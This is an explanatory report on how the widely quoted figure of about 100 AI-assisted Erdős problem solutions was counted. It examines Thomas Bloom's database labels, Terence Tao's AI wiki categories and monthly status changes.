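# How the figure of about 100 AI-assisted Erdős problem solutions was counted

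## What are the Erdős problems, and what was reported in February 2026?

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised, mostly in number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things). Since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them in an online database, where each problem has a number and a label such as "open" or "solved". In February 2026 the magazine Scientific American reported that artificial intelligence tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October 2025. A day later, the news site Semafor repeated the figure as a count of problems that AI had helped solve, which is a different claim. Neither publication explained how the number was reached.

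### Erdős and his questions

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, turning up uninvited at colleagues' doors and announcing "My brain is open", according to Scientific American's *This Nomadic Eccentric Was the Most Prolific Mathematician in History*. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, many containing open questions, and posed more in his letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* puts the number of questions in the thousands. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important. A foundation still honours the prizes, but Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) found that solvers had claimed only a handful in 20 years, although he had put bounties on hundreds of problems.

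The questions are usually short, but they can be very hard. One asks whether every fraction 4/n, for n from 2 up, is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5 it is, since 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Erdős described his favourite problems as possible "acorns" in a passage on UC San Diego's website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, and many of them had resisted the best mathematicians for decades.

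Some problems were open only because nobody had tried to solve them. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance", and in how much work people had already put into them. The unit distance problem of 1946 (#90) is at the top of the range: given n points on a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Mathematicians wrote many papers on it before an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. But according to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the problems that AI has solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

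This unevenness makes any count of solved problems hard to interpret, since #90 and a forgotten minor problem each add one to the total. Solutions to minor problems can also get lost, because a mathematician who finds one may not think it worth a journal article, and later authors rarely cite it. Some people have solved an Erdős problem without knowing that he had posed it.

### Bloom's database

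Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, had long liked Erdős's style of question but found it hard to track which problems had been solved and which had just been forgotten. Quanta Magazine dates the website to early 2023, and Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, dates it to around May of that year. Bloom started it for his own use with a couple of hundred problems and had ChatGPT write the code. He hoped modern techniques would resolve many of the obscure questions and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

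The list is a selection. On the site's page of frequently asked questions Bloom explains that he aims to include all the *interesting* Erdős problems, by his own "personal and subjective" judgement. He takes in any problem that Erdős put on a published list or offered money for, and usually leaves out technical questions that make little sense on their own. He also rewrites statements that he finds unclear, and adds some problems by other people that Erdős liked to repeat. So the 1,179 problems on the site in February 2026 were the ones Bloom had entered by then. (By October there were 1,221.)

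The label "open" means that the site has no record of a solution. Bloom warns readers that an "open" problem may already have been solved, and he asks them to search the literature before putting serious effort into one.

The list was already changing before people seriously used AI on it. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems whose status changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month, and notes that some of these had been solved years earlier. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where amateurs and professionals began to trade references and arguments, and the pace picked up. Some of the problems marked "solved" after October 2025 would presumably have reached that status without AI, so the total number of changes does not by itself measure AI's contribution.

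### Language models, proofs and Lean

The AI tools used on the Erdős problems are mostly language models, which are computer programs trained on huge amounts of text until they can produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A mathematician can ask a model whether anyone has solved a problem, and it may return a reference to an old paper. The mathematician can also ask it to solve the problem, and it may write out an argument of its own.

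That argument may be wrong even if it sounds confident. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, helped to run First Proof, a test in February 2026 that gave AI systems ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. Williams told Scientific American that about 90 percent of the time, a language model will come up with something and "sound confident about it". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the first submissions and judged that most were bogus and a few might be correct.

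Mathematicians want a proof, a chain of reasoning that establishes a statement in every case it covers. Testing the 4/n question on the first billion values of n would not prove it, because the next value might fail, but a single failure would disprove it. Other mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which takes time and expertise and sometimes lets an error through.

Lean is a program that does this checking mechanically. A person or an AI writes the statement and every step of the argument in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. A confident tone therefore can't get a wrong proof accepted. If the code compiles, then however clumsy the argument may be, "the argument is complete and correct", as the blog post *Accelerating mathematics* puts it.

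A claim that a problem is "in Lean" may mean only that the question has been written in Lean, which proves nothing. Writing a solution in Lean is a different job, as Willems points out in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. Lean also checks only the statement it receives, so a person has to confirm that this statement matches what Erdős asked. Bloom did so himself for each machine-translated statement in the *FrontierMath Erdős* test. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new, since a proof from the 1970s would pass too.

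### The Scientific American article

The figure of about 100 comes from *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, an article by the journalist Joseph Howlett that Scientific American published on 12 February 2026. It opens with Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, who asked ChatGPT about problem #339 in October 2025 and got back a reference to an existing solution. Howlett then writes that AI tools have "helped transfer about 100 Erdős problems into the 'solved' column since October".

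Howlett's wording is careful. He describes the "transfer" of problems to a column in a list, and does not say that AI solved 100 of them. He then explains how AI helped. Most of this help was "a kind of souped-up literature search", like Sawhney's. In "many cases" language models had "pieced together extant theorems", often in dialogue with a mathematician, to form new or improved solutions. In "at least two cases" a model had constructed an original and valid proof of a previously unsolved problem "with little input from a human".

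The article's strongest claim is that a machine did original mathematics more or less alone, and Howlett applies it to at least two problems. The "about 100" solutions came mainly from searching the existing literature.

Howlett's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026) cites as its source "a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao", who works at the University of California, Los Angeles. A copy of the article that prints its link addresses shows that the link leads to the AI wiki, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems.

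Howlett gives no further details that would help a reader check the number. He does not name the two problems with original proofs, or say how or on what day he or anyone else counted to about 100. He gives no figures for "the bulk" or "many cases". It is also unclear whether the total includes partial solutions, although he mentions 11 of them, from a search by Sawhney and a colleague, in the paragraph just before.

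Howlett's phrase "new or improved solutions" may refer only to the 100 changes of status, or to everything AI had done on the Erdős problems, including those changes. The word "improved" suggests the broader reading. A problem that already has a solution should no longer be listed as "open", so improving the solution would not normally change its status.

None of this is unusual for a magazine feature, and the figure is not the article's main subject. The piece is about the use of language models in mathematics generally, with First Proof as its other main example, and the mathematicians in it are more cautious than the number suggests. Litt complains that parts of the internet have "vastly overhyped" every individual result. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on several Erdős problems with Google DeepMind, wanted a benchmark of broader mathematical interest. (At least one other number in the article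 is loose: Howlett places Erdős's death "nearly two decades" before October 2025, when it was 29 years.)

Howlett's verdict that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems" was outdated within three months, when the unit distance result came. In August 2026 Bloom selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open, and by late October the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of them as solved. These later results cannot be included in a count from February.

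### How the claim changed in a day

On 13 February Semafor ran a summary of three short paragraphs under the headline *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (Semafor, 2026). According to its opening sentence, AI tools "helped solve around 100 extant problems". The summary gives the same number but omits Howlett's column, which left open the possibility that the solutions already existed. The headline also omits the word "helped".

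Semafor also says Erdős proposed 1,179 conjectures, and glosses the word as "unproved math statements". Howlett contributed to this by calling the 1,179 problems "conjectures left behind" by Erdős, but he also calls the website an updated record, and the gloss is Semafor's own. It is wrong for a large part of the list, because many of the problems had already been solved. Willems has reconstructed the database month by month, and his figures add up to 472 solved problems at the end of January 2026 and 480 at the end of February, or between 40.0% and 40.7% of 1,179. The exact share depends on which labels count as solved, a question Huschenbeth (2026) raised among Lean users that same month in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, but any sensible reading gives about two in five.

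One of those solved problems is #164, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The question is whether a certain sum over such a set is largest when the set is the prime numbers. In 2023, Jared Lichtman published a proof that it is. Semafor's description implies that this is still unproved.

Not all of Semafor's changes make AI look better. The summary keeps the phrase about literature search and the "at least two cases", but it describes the search as finding "existing solutions to similar problems", when Sawhney found a solution to the very problem he had asked about. It also says the searching happened "at first", which implies that AI has since moved on to other work, whereas Howlett describes it as the bulk of the help over the whole period. Howlett reports a prediction that work with AI as a stated contributor would first pass peer review at major journals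 in 2026, but Semafor describes AI as becoming a named contributor on papers and doesn't mention peer review.

Other outlets did less; for example, Human Progress, a site that collects good news, reprinted Howlett's paragraph word for word. That paragraph covered the column, the literature search and the two cases, in that order.

The two versions differ because a problem can be marked "solved" in the database without anyone having solved it that day. The label changes when the people who keep the list learn of a solution and accept it. That solution may be a week or fifty years old, and it may come from a language model or from a mathematician who never knew that Erdős had posed the problem. The solution to #339 already existed when Sawhney typed in his question, and the list changed afterwards.

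## How does the database record that a problem has been solved?

A problem usually moves to "solved" after someone reports a solution and other people check it. Bloom then edits the problem's page on the website, and he or a volunteer edits its entry in a public data file called problems.yaml. The process is informal, and the steps don't always come in that order.

### From a claim to an edit

Each problem has its own page and discussion thread, where anyone can object to a claim. Bloom asks people with news about a problem to comment there or email him. Quanta Magazine describes an exchange about #1102, a problem about sets of whole numbers that have no repeated prime factor. In early November 2025, Wouter van Doorn posted progress he had made without AI. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but after a quick exchange of messages he agreed that the argument worked.

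Sometimes a proposed solution turns out to be old. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to #333 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2's solution was therefore not the first, but the 1977 paper was still a reason to mark #333 as solved. By 4 January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to #728, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto checked it in Lean using Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic.

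All this depends on volunteers with time and expertise, and AI has made their job harder. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked and that no human has read.

Some solutions reach the database without public debate. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that ran an AI agent on 700 problems marked "open". The team's own mathematicians checked the answers and sent the results to Bloom, and the team expected the database to be up to date by the time the paper appeared. Alexeev automated most of the process for solutions that people had already found. His program had ChatGPT explain a known solution and Aristotle write it in Lean. It then posted the Lean proof to GitHub and drafted a comment for the problem's page, which Alexeev read before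 posting.

Once Bloom accepts a solution, he edits the problem's page on the Erdős Problems website. The page for #164, for example, has the banner "This has been solved in the affirmative", and the commentary underneath credits Lichtman and cites his paper. A separate plain-text data file on GitHub has an entry for each problem. People other than Bloom can update this file, and GitHub keeps the earlier versions.

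### The labels in problems.yaml

Each problem in the file has one of ten status labels. Willems counted the problems under each label on 17 October 2026, when the database held 1,221.

| Label | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No known solution, and no finite computation could settle it | 593 |
| Falsifiable | Unsolved, but a finite counterexample would disprove it | 25 |
| Verifiable | Unsolved, but a finite example would prove it | 7 |
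| Decidable | Settled except for a finite computation | 8 |
| Proved | The answer is yes | 336 |
| Disproved | The answer is no | 139 |
| Solved | Settled in some way other than a proof or disproof | 101 |
| Not provable | The standard axioms cannot prove it | 3 |
| Not disprovable | The standard axioms cannot disprove it | 6 |
| Independent | The standard axioms can do neither | 3 |

The question about 4/n is "falsifiable" in this sense. If it fails for some n, a computer can confirm that, because only finitely many sets of three fractions could add up to 4/n. The last three labels refer to ZFC, the axioms of set theory, which are the basic assumptions from which mathematicians derive nearly everything else.

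The label "solved" is narrower than the "solved" column Howlett wrote about. It is for questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as how large a certain kind of set can be (#882). People who talk about the solved problems in the database usually mean all those labelled "proved", "disproved" or "solved", which totalled 576 in October 2026.

The file also has a mark for problems whose solution someone has written in Lean. Alexeev counted 17 of these in early December 2025, and Willems counted 318 in October 2026. The mark is separate from the status label and from the "Formalised statement?" line on each problem's page, which shows only whether the question has been formalised. For example, that line reads "Yes" for #143, an open problem.

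Each entry gives the dates when the problem's status last changed and when its Lean information was last updated. Finding earlier changes requires comparing old versions of the file. Willems did this, and his month-by-month record includes six cases in which a problem lost its resolved status, three in October 2025 and three in December.

### Bloom's two settings

The website shows each problem with a label and a colour, which is green for solved and red for open. Bloom explained on 6 February 2026, in the online discussion that Huschenbeth had started four days earlier, that the label comes "directly from the wiki these days (so others can update it)" and that he sets the colour by hand. The two usually agree, because he or someone else updates the file at about the time he changes the site.

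Bloom uses "the wiki" to mean the GitHub repository that holds problems.yaml. This repository is easy to confuse with the AI wiki, the page Howlett cited, because both are on GitHub and Tao has worked on both. The AI wiki has its own categories, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it as an "observational register of heterogeneous activity". Its entries record what AI tools did on a problem, which may still be open.

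Bloom added that the label is only a "sometimes somewhat arbitrary" summary of the results he describes on the website. He wrote that for many problems, it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved.

Two pages from December 2025 show what he means. The set in #882 can have at most about log₂ n members, where n is the largest number allowed in it. The page gives a lower limit of log₂ n − 1 for this maximum, and an upper limit slightly above log₂ n, with a gap that grows extremely slowly as n increases. Nobody had found the exact maximum, but the problem was labelled "solved". In #143, for which Erdős offered $500, the question is whether a certain kind of infinite set must be sparse, and he suggested two precise definitions of "sparse". Three mathematicians had proved that the set must be sparse under one of them, but the problem was still labelled "open".

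Adamczewski and Bloom mention similar decisions about problems that a Google DeepMind agent worked on in 2026. The word "density" in one part of #741 can mean three things. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another. The third is still unsettled, but Bloom's site lists #741 as solved. The agent also settled two of the three parts of #12, which remains open.

None of these decisions seems unreasonable. But two careful people could make them differently, and each one moves the total by one.

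### Problem #580 and the number of open problems

Bloom's example of a doubtful case was a statement that someone has proved for all sufficiently large numbers, so that only a finite computation remains. Problem #580 is one such case.

The problem is about graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. Suppose a graph has n points, and at least half of them have at least n/2 neighbours each. The question is whether the graph must contain every tree with up to n/2 points. For example, if a graph has eight points and at least four of them have four or more neighbours, must it contain both kinds of tree that four points can form, a chain and a star?

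According to *The (n/2-n/2-n/2) conjecture*, a page on UC San Diego's website, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi published a weaker version in 1995, which requires slightly more than half the points to have slightly more than n/2 neighbours. In 2011 Yi Zhao proved the conjecture itself for every sufficiently large n. Only finitely many smaller values of n remain, each with finitely many graphs, so the problem is labelled "decidable".

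Nobody could in practice check all those graphs one by one, because there are 2¹⁷¹ ways to draw lines among 19 labelled points, a number with 52 digits. *Certified SAT Verification of the Vertex Formulation of Erdős Problem #580*, a preprint of July 2026, confirmed the statement for every n up to 19 by avoiding most of the search. Only n = 18 needed new computing. For that value, general theorems covered 42 of the 47 trees on nine points, and a computer ruled out a counterexample for the other five.

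The preprint also notes that the website's wording is weaker than the classical conjecture. The website asks about trees with up to n/2 points, while the classical version asks about trees with up to n/2 lines, and so one more point. An answer to the website's question would therefore not settle the classical one.

In February 2026, Huschenbeth was trying to work out which problems a Lean project should treat as open. He first proposed counting those labelled "open", "verifiable" and "falsifiable", which gave 685 problems on 2 February. He then found that #580 was red despite its label, and guessed that this was because the remaining computation would be "galactic". He and Moritz Firsching agreed to include the eight "decidable" problems as well, which makes 693.

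Of the 1,179 problems in the database, 494 are not open under the first rule and 486 under the second. In a paper dated the same day, Feng and colleagues report 483 as solved. Willems's figure of 472 for the end of January includes only problems labelled "proved", "disproved" or "solved". Much of the difference probably comes from the "decidable" problems and the dozen or so with set-theory labels.

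So four reasonable counts from within a few days of each other differ by as much as 22. Most of this difference cancels out if someone measures change over time using the same rule at both ends. But taking the starting figure from one source and the final figure from another could make the increase about 20 solutions too large or too small.

The number of open problems is also a poor measure of progress, because Bloom keeps adding to the list. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 open problems on 31 October 2025. Huschenbeth got the same number three months later, although the database had grown from 1,105 problems to 1,179. Sawhney and Sellke don't list the labels they included, so the match may be partly coincidence. Willems found the same pattern over a longer period. Between September 2025 and October 2026,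 the number of resolved problems rose by 224, and the number of unresolved problems rose by five.

### What "open" means

In the December 2025 pages, Bloom repeats his warning about the label in a disclaimer below each open problem, writing that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website".

Feng and colleagues quote an earlier paper's rough definition, under which a problem is "open" if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A failed search is some evidence that a problem is unsolved, but the search may have been short. Sawhney and Sellke explain that even a long search can fail because Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across many disorganised sources, and most mathematicians have forgotten some of the solutions. Of the 13 "open" problems on which the Google DeepMind team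 reported results, eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already.

The Lean user Yaël Dillies joked that the team's paper was a long way of saying that Bloom "doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published". Nobody could, but the limitation matters when people use the database's labels as data. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the Google DeepMind team took the "open" labels for its 700 test problems from the database, and that nobody had independently judged those problems to be open. The same limitation applies to any count of problems that moved from "open" to "solved".

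### What the file leaves out

The file doesn't record who found a solution, or whether it was a person or an AI. That information is usually in Bloom's commentary or in the thread, which somebody has to read problem by problem. Willems marks the release dates of AI models on his charts, so he warns users that the dates of status changes don't show which model helped with a problem, or whether any did. The Lean mark doesn't show that an AI found the solution either, because Alexeev used AI to write Lean versions of solutions that people had found.

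The file also does not record whether a solution was new. The label for #333 would have changed in the same way if Barreto's solution had been the first, rather than one in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether solutions were new and answered the intended questions than on any other part of their project, but a person can edit the status label without checking for novelty.

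Changes to the wording of a problem are harder still to trace. Lee (2025), in *Tracking update of Erdos problem website (and Erdos 975)*, noticed that #975 had changed while he was working on it. The problem had required a polynomial's value to be at least 1 for every n. After comments from Lee and another user, it required this only for sufficiently large n. The change made no mathematical difference, but Lee worried about others that might. Tao answered in September 2025 that the database had no way of tracking such changes.

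Bloom responded the next day by adding a "last edited" line to the website. Most pages lacked the line at first because he had only just started storing the dates. The date also changes when he edits his commentary, so a reader can't tell from it whether the question itself has changed. Alexeev reports that the statements of #124 and #488 changed after Aristotle had settled earlier versions. In such cases, the status in the file may concern a different question from the one Aristotle answered.

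### Delay

The database can list a problem as open long after it has been solved. For #333 the delay was about 48 years. Google DeepMind's agent, run between 2 and 9 December 2025, found that the problem already had a published solution, but the team held back its results while it checked them all, which added the last few weeks to the delay. At Christmas, Barreto still thought the problem was unsolved.

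Even after Lean has accepted a proof, a person must change the problem's status. On 17 October 2026, five problems had a Lean solution recorded in the file but were still labelled unresolved. Willems explains that a Lean solution may go into the file before anyone has reviewed it and updated the status.

In October 2026 OpenAI also released more than 700 proofs. According to Epoch AI (2026), these solved many of the 68 difficult problems that Bloom had selected in August. Willems's count of 576 resolved problems does not include that release, because the latest change to resolved status he had recorded by 17 October was for #547, on 18 September.

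## How did the AI wiki classify what AI had done?

The AI wiki, which Scientific American cited for its figure, records what AI contributed, which the database's data file leaves out. Tao started the wiki after attention to the database rose sharply in late 2025, and others helped maintain it. In early January 2026, about five weeks before Howlett's article, the wiki had nine lists, sorted by the kind of work AI had done.

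### The nine lists and the coloured marks

| List in early January 2026 | What an entry recorded |
|---|---|
| AI results on open problems | An AI's argument, with no earlier solution known |
| AI solutions later found in the literature | An AI's argument for a problem that turned out to have a published solution |
| AI applied to solved problems | An AI's work on a problem that people already knew to be solved |
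| Human collaborations | Mathematics that people and AI worked out together |
| Literature reviews | An AI search for earlier work on a problem |
| Formalizations | A proof that AI helped to write in Lean |
| Secondary use | AI help with supporting tasks |
| Rewriting | AI help with the wording of a proof |
| Pending assessment | A claim that nobody had finished checking |

The first three lists differ mainly in when people learned of an earlier solution, so the same correct proof by a model could belong on any of them. If nobody knows of an earlier solution, the proof is a result on an open problem. If someone finds one after the model writes its proof, even a day later, the proof belongs with the solutions later found in the literature. If people already knew of one, the model was working on a solved problem.

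Each entry also had a coloured mark, which was green for a full result, yellow for a partial one and red for a failure. In some lists a green mark means that an AI helped to solve a problem, but in others it does not. Among the literature reviews it means that a search found an old solution, and among the formalizations it means that there is a complete proof in Lean, which may be a proof that a person found decades ago.

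One project could have results in two colours. For their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the database did not mark as solved, and they reported partial progress in the literature on ten others. All 20 are literature finds, but only the first ten were a reason to change a problem's status.

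In a January post, Tao wrote that the solutions listed on the wiki tended to be easier or less novel the more of the work an AI had done. His range began with short solutions that an AI had produced by itself, mostly with a standard technique. AI modifications of existing solutions came next, which might turn a partial solution into a full one, followed by collaborations in which AI supplied key steps or calculations. The range ended with difficult research papers by people who had used AI only for code, numerical work, references or pictures.

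Tao's levels don't match the nine lists exactly. For example, the modified solutions had no list of their own in January, although the page later gained a similar category. The pattern is also partly due to selection, as Tao explained in another post, which The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises. It is easy to run an AI on hundreds of obscure problems without supervision, and many of these have simple solutions, while people spend their own time on the harder problems.

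### Rows and problems

Each row in a list recorded one contribution, and a problem could have several rows. Problems #1026, #1043 and #124 each appeared more than once on the page in early January.

The same problem number can appear in more than one row for different reasons. Several people solved #1026 together in about 48 hours, using different AI tools for different parts of the job, so no single list could describe what AI had done. #1043 has a row among the literature reviews because GPT-5 found a published solution, and any later use of AI on that problem was a different kind of work. Aristotle settled one version of #124 and Bloom's site then changed the statement, so two rows with that number may concern different questions.

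These three problems take up at least six rows but can add at most three to a count of solved problems. Anyone who counted the green marks on the page in January would have counted some problems twice. Removing the duplicates requires comparing the problem numbers across all nine lists.

### How an entry changed lists

A new claim could stay in the "pending assessment" list until someone checked it. To place it elsewhere, people had to decide whether the argument was correct, whether it settled the whole problem, how much of the argument came from a person, and whether anyone had already published a solution.

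The discussion of #728 shows two of these checks. After Barreto announced the proof on 4 January, it was unclear whether a person had contributed an observation that led to it. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had. A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, then searched for one to #728 but found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof. The problem would have been classified as a human collaboration if Barreto had said that a person contributed the observation, or as a solution later found in the literature if KoishiChan had found an old paper that solved it.

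Neither check was final. The write-up includes the caveat that an earlier solution might exist, since nobody can prove that one doesn't. An earlier solution did exist for #397, another problem for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to the 2012 test China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

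Finding an old paper can turn a new result into a rediscovery, and that change is unlikely to be reversed. So at any given date, the list of AI results on open problems probably included a few entries that would later have to be removed. A count from that list is therefore provisional, even if everyone who worked on it was careful.

Some cases are hard to classify. Soon after the solution to #728 appeared, people noticed that its methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. The 2014 paper had not addressed #728, but Pomerance wrote a short note showing how its methods solve the problem. Whether the AI's solution was "already in the literature" depends on whether that phrase covers a method that would have worked or only a published answer.

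For most of the page's life, the pending list was short. Tao wrote in the spring of 2026 that it used to hold one or two solutions at a time. After the release of GPT-5.5 and the publicity around #1196, it held nearly 20 claimed full or partial solutions, which Tao called an unprecedented backlog. AI could now produce proofs faster than people could check or absorb them. Counting everything on the page would have included these unchecked claims and, from that spring onwards, noticeably raised the total.

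### Tao's warnings

Tao put several warnings on the page before Howlett wrote about it, and The Decoder reported some of them in January. Two of the warnings are that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that a problem listed as open may already have a published solution.

Tao also warned that the page could not show how often AI tools succeed, because people rarely report their failures. In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) called this one of the biggest biases in judging the tools' true success rate. The page marked failures in red, but only those that someone had made public. If a person tried a model on 50 problems and made no progress, the page would normally not record it.

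For these reasons the page advised readers against comparing raw counts. Suppose one company's model has ten green marks and another's has two. The ten may be for problems nobody had looked at, and the two for problems specialists had worked on for years. The first company may also have tried 700 problems and the second only five. The page gives no way to correct for either difference. The slide deck *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026) adds that the page says it is not a benchmark, which is a test where every system attempts the same problems under the same conditions.

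The same objections apply to comparisons over time. The list could be longer in March than in January because the models had improved, more people were using them, or someone had added a batch of old results.

### The later categories

By June 2026 the page used a different scheme, which separated AI's main role in the mathematics from its supporting roles. The main role depended on whether human involvement was "significant" and whether comparable literature was known.

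The wiki used three categories for entries without significant human involvement: "AI standalone" if nobody had identified comparable literature, "AI alongside literature" if someone had identified it afterwards, and "AI building on literature" if people knew of it beforehand. If human involvement was significant, the wiki classified the entry as a human–AI collaboration, regardless of any comparable literature.

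This was clearer than the January scheme in that the word "comparable" covers a case like #728, where an older paper had the method but not the answer. Someone still has to judge how similar two arguments must be to count as comparable.

The word "significant" also requires judgement. According to The Decoder, Tao described the solution to #728 as "more or less" autonomous after some initial feedback, so even a leading example of an AI working alone involved some human input. Liam Price's method is another borderline case. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, gives that solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the argument seems to work, according to Quanta Magazine. This takes patience and some skill, but Price admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify the results. Price's involvement would probably be non-significant if judged by where the mathematical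 ideas came from, but might be significant if judged by whether the solution would exist without Price.

The supporting roles were literature search, formalization, rewriting and computation. The page also used more outcome labels than the three colours. The slides list full solutions, candidate solutions, partial results, incorrect proofs and arguments with major gaps.

### The final counts

The last data on the page are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey co-written by Tao, counted the entries in a copy accessed on 4 September.

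| Category | Different problems | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | 3 | 3 |

The survey removed duplicates within each category, which is why the two columns differ, but not between categories, so the numbers of problems can't be added together. For #728, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof, Aristotle wrote it in Lean, and ChatGPT turned the Lean version into readable prose. A solution like this could put the same problem in three categories.

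Adding up the column anyway gives 507, more than twice the 224 problems by which the database's resolved total rose between September 2025 and October 2026. The number of different problems on the page is between 184, the size of the largest category, and 507. For the four main roles alone, it is between 116 and 234. These ranges can't be narrowed from the published counts, which don't show which problems appear in more than one category.

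Counting each problem only once would still overstate the number of solutions. According to the survey, the page mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified outcomes, and the counts include all of them. The 57 problems in the "AI standalone" category are therefore those on which an AI produced a result largely by itself, whether that result was a full solution, a partial one or wrong.

Formalization is the largest category, but it has only a weak connection to new solutions, since an entry may concern a problem that was marked "solved" before anyone used AI on it. The category is also narrower than the Lean mark in the data file, which 318 problems had by October. (Some of the difference will be due to the later date and to proofs that people wrote without AI.)

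The category sizes roughly show what contributors chose to record. Formalization, collaboration and literature search each cover more problems than AI working alone. But the survey treats this as a description of the page, not of AI's work in general, because the entries are selective and nobody knows how many attempts were made.

According to the survey, the page carried a notice in September that it was no longer updated. Quanta Magazine had reported in August that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on getting work done. That may be connected with the end of the updates, but Quanta does not say so. The final counts include the period of the unit distance result in May. They stop before 1 August, when OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved three more of Erdős's problems, and before the company's large release in October.

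### The page on 12 February

Howlett's article appeared between the January version and the final one. It links to the page's general address, which shows the current text, so readers who followed the link in the summer saw different categories and later data. Howlett did not cite a particular revision, but GitHub keeps earlier revisions of wiki pages, and one from the right week could show what he saw. *From Solvers to Research* acknowledges that its reference does not specify a version either, and that another person may therefore be unable to repeat its count.

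The early January lists are the closest dated description of the page, but more entries could have been added in the five weeks before the article came out. During that time Google DeepMind published its results on 13 problems, and hobbyists continued to post solutions from GPT-5.2. The categories may have changed as well. The survey and the slides describe the later scheme but don't give the date it was introduced, so Howlett could have taken the figure from the nine lists, the later categories, or some arrangement in between.

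## Where could the figure of about 100 have come from?

The closest match in the public records is the increase of 97 in the database's total of solved problems between the start of October 2025 and the end of January 2026. But that increase includes problems that people solved without AI, and others that already had a solution when Bloom added them to the site. Only 80 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in those four months, and at most 88 had done so by the time the article appeared. In early January, the AI wiki, which Howlett cites as his source, listed about 25 problems that AI had settled, helped to settle or found already settled. Howlett doesn't explain how he counted, so any account of where his number came from is partly a guess.

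### The monthly record

Willems compared saved versions of problems.yaml to find when problems gained or lost a resolved status, by which he means "proved", "disproved" or "solved". The table gives his monthly figures. The totals in the last column follow from those figures and the 576 resolved problems he counted in October 2026.

| Month | Moved to resolved | Added already resolved | Reversed or removed | Net change | Resolved at end of month |
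|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (part) | 6 | 17 | 0 | +23 | 375 |
| October | 28 | 7 | 3 | +32 | 407 |
| November | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 410 |
| December | 21 | 9 | 3 | +27 | 437 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 | 1 | +35 | 472 |
| February | 8 | 0 | 0 | +8 | 480 |
| March | 8 | 1 | 0 | +9 | 489 |
| April | 22 | 11 | 0 | +33 | 522 |
| May | 19 | 0 | 0 | +19 | 541 |
| June | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 544 |
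| July | 12 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 556 |
| August | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 561 |
| September | 14 | 1 | 0 | +15 | 576 |
| October (to the 17th) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 576 |

The resolved total can rise either when someone changes a listed problem's label to resolved or when Bloom adds a problem whose solution he already knows. For example, if he finds a question in one of Erdős's old papers and a later paper that answers it, adding the problem raises the total by one even if nobody has solved anything that month.

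### Problems that moved from "open" to "solved"

Howlett wrote in Scientific American that AI tools had "helped transfer" problems into the "solved" column. Taken literally, this describes problems that were listed as open and then changed status. From October to January there were 28 + 3 + 21 + 28 = 80 such changes. There were eight more in February, and the article came out on the 12th of that month, so the total by then was between 80 and 88. Six problems lost their resolved status in the same period, and subtracting them leaves 74 to 82.

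A count of 88 is too low for "about 100". A writer who had counted 88 would more naturally have written "nearly 90". The count since the start of October was only 96 at the end of March and passed 100 in April, about two months after the article.

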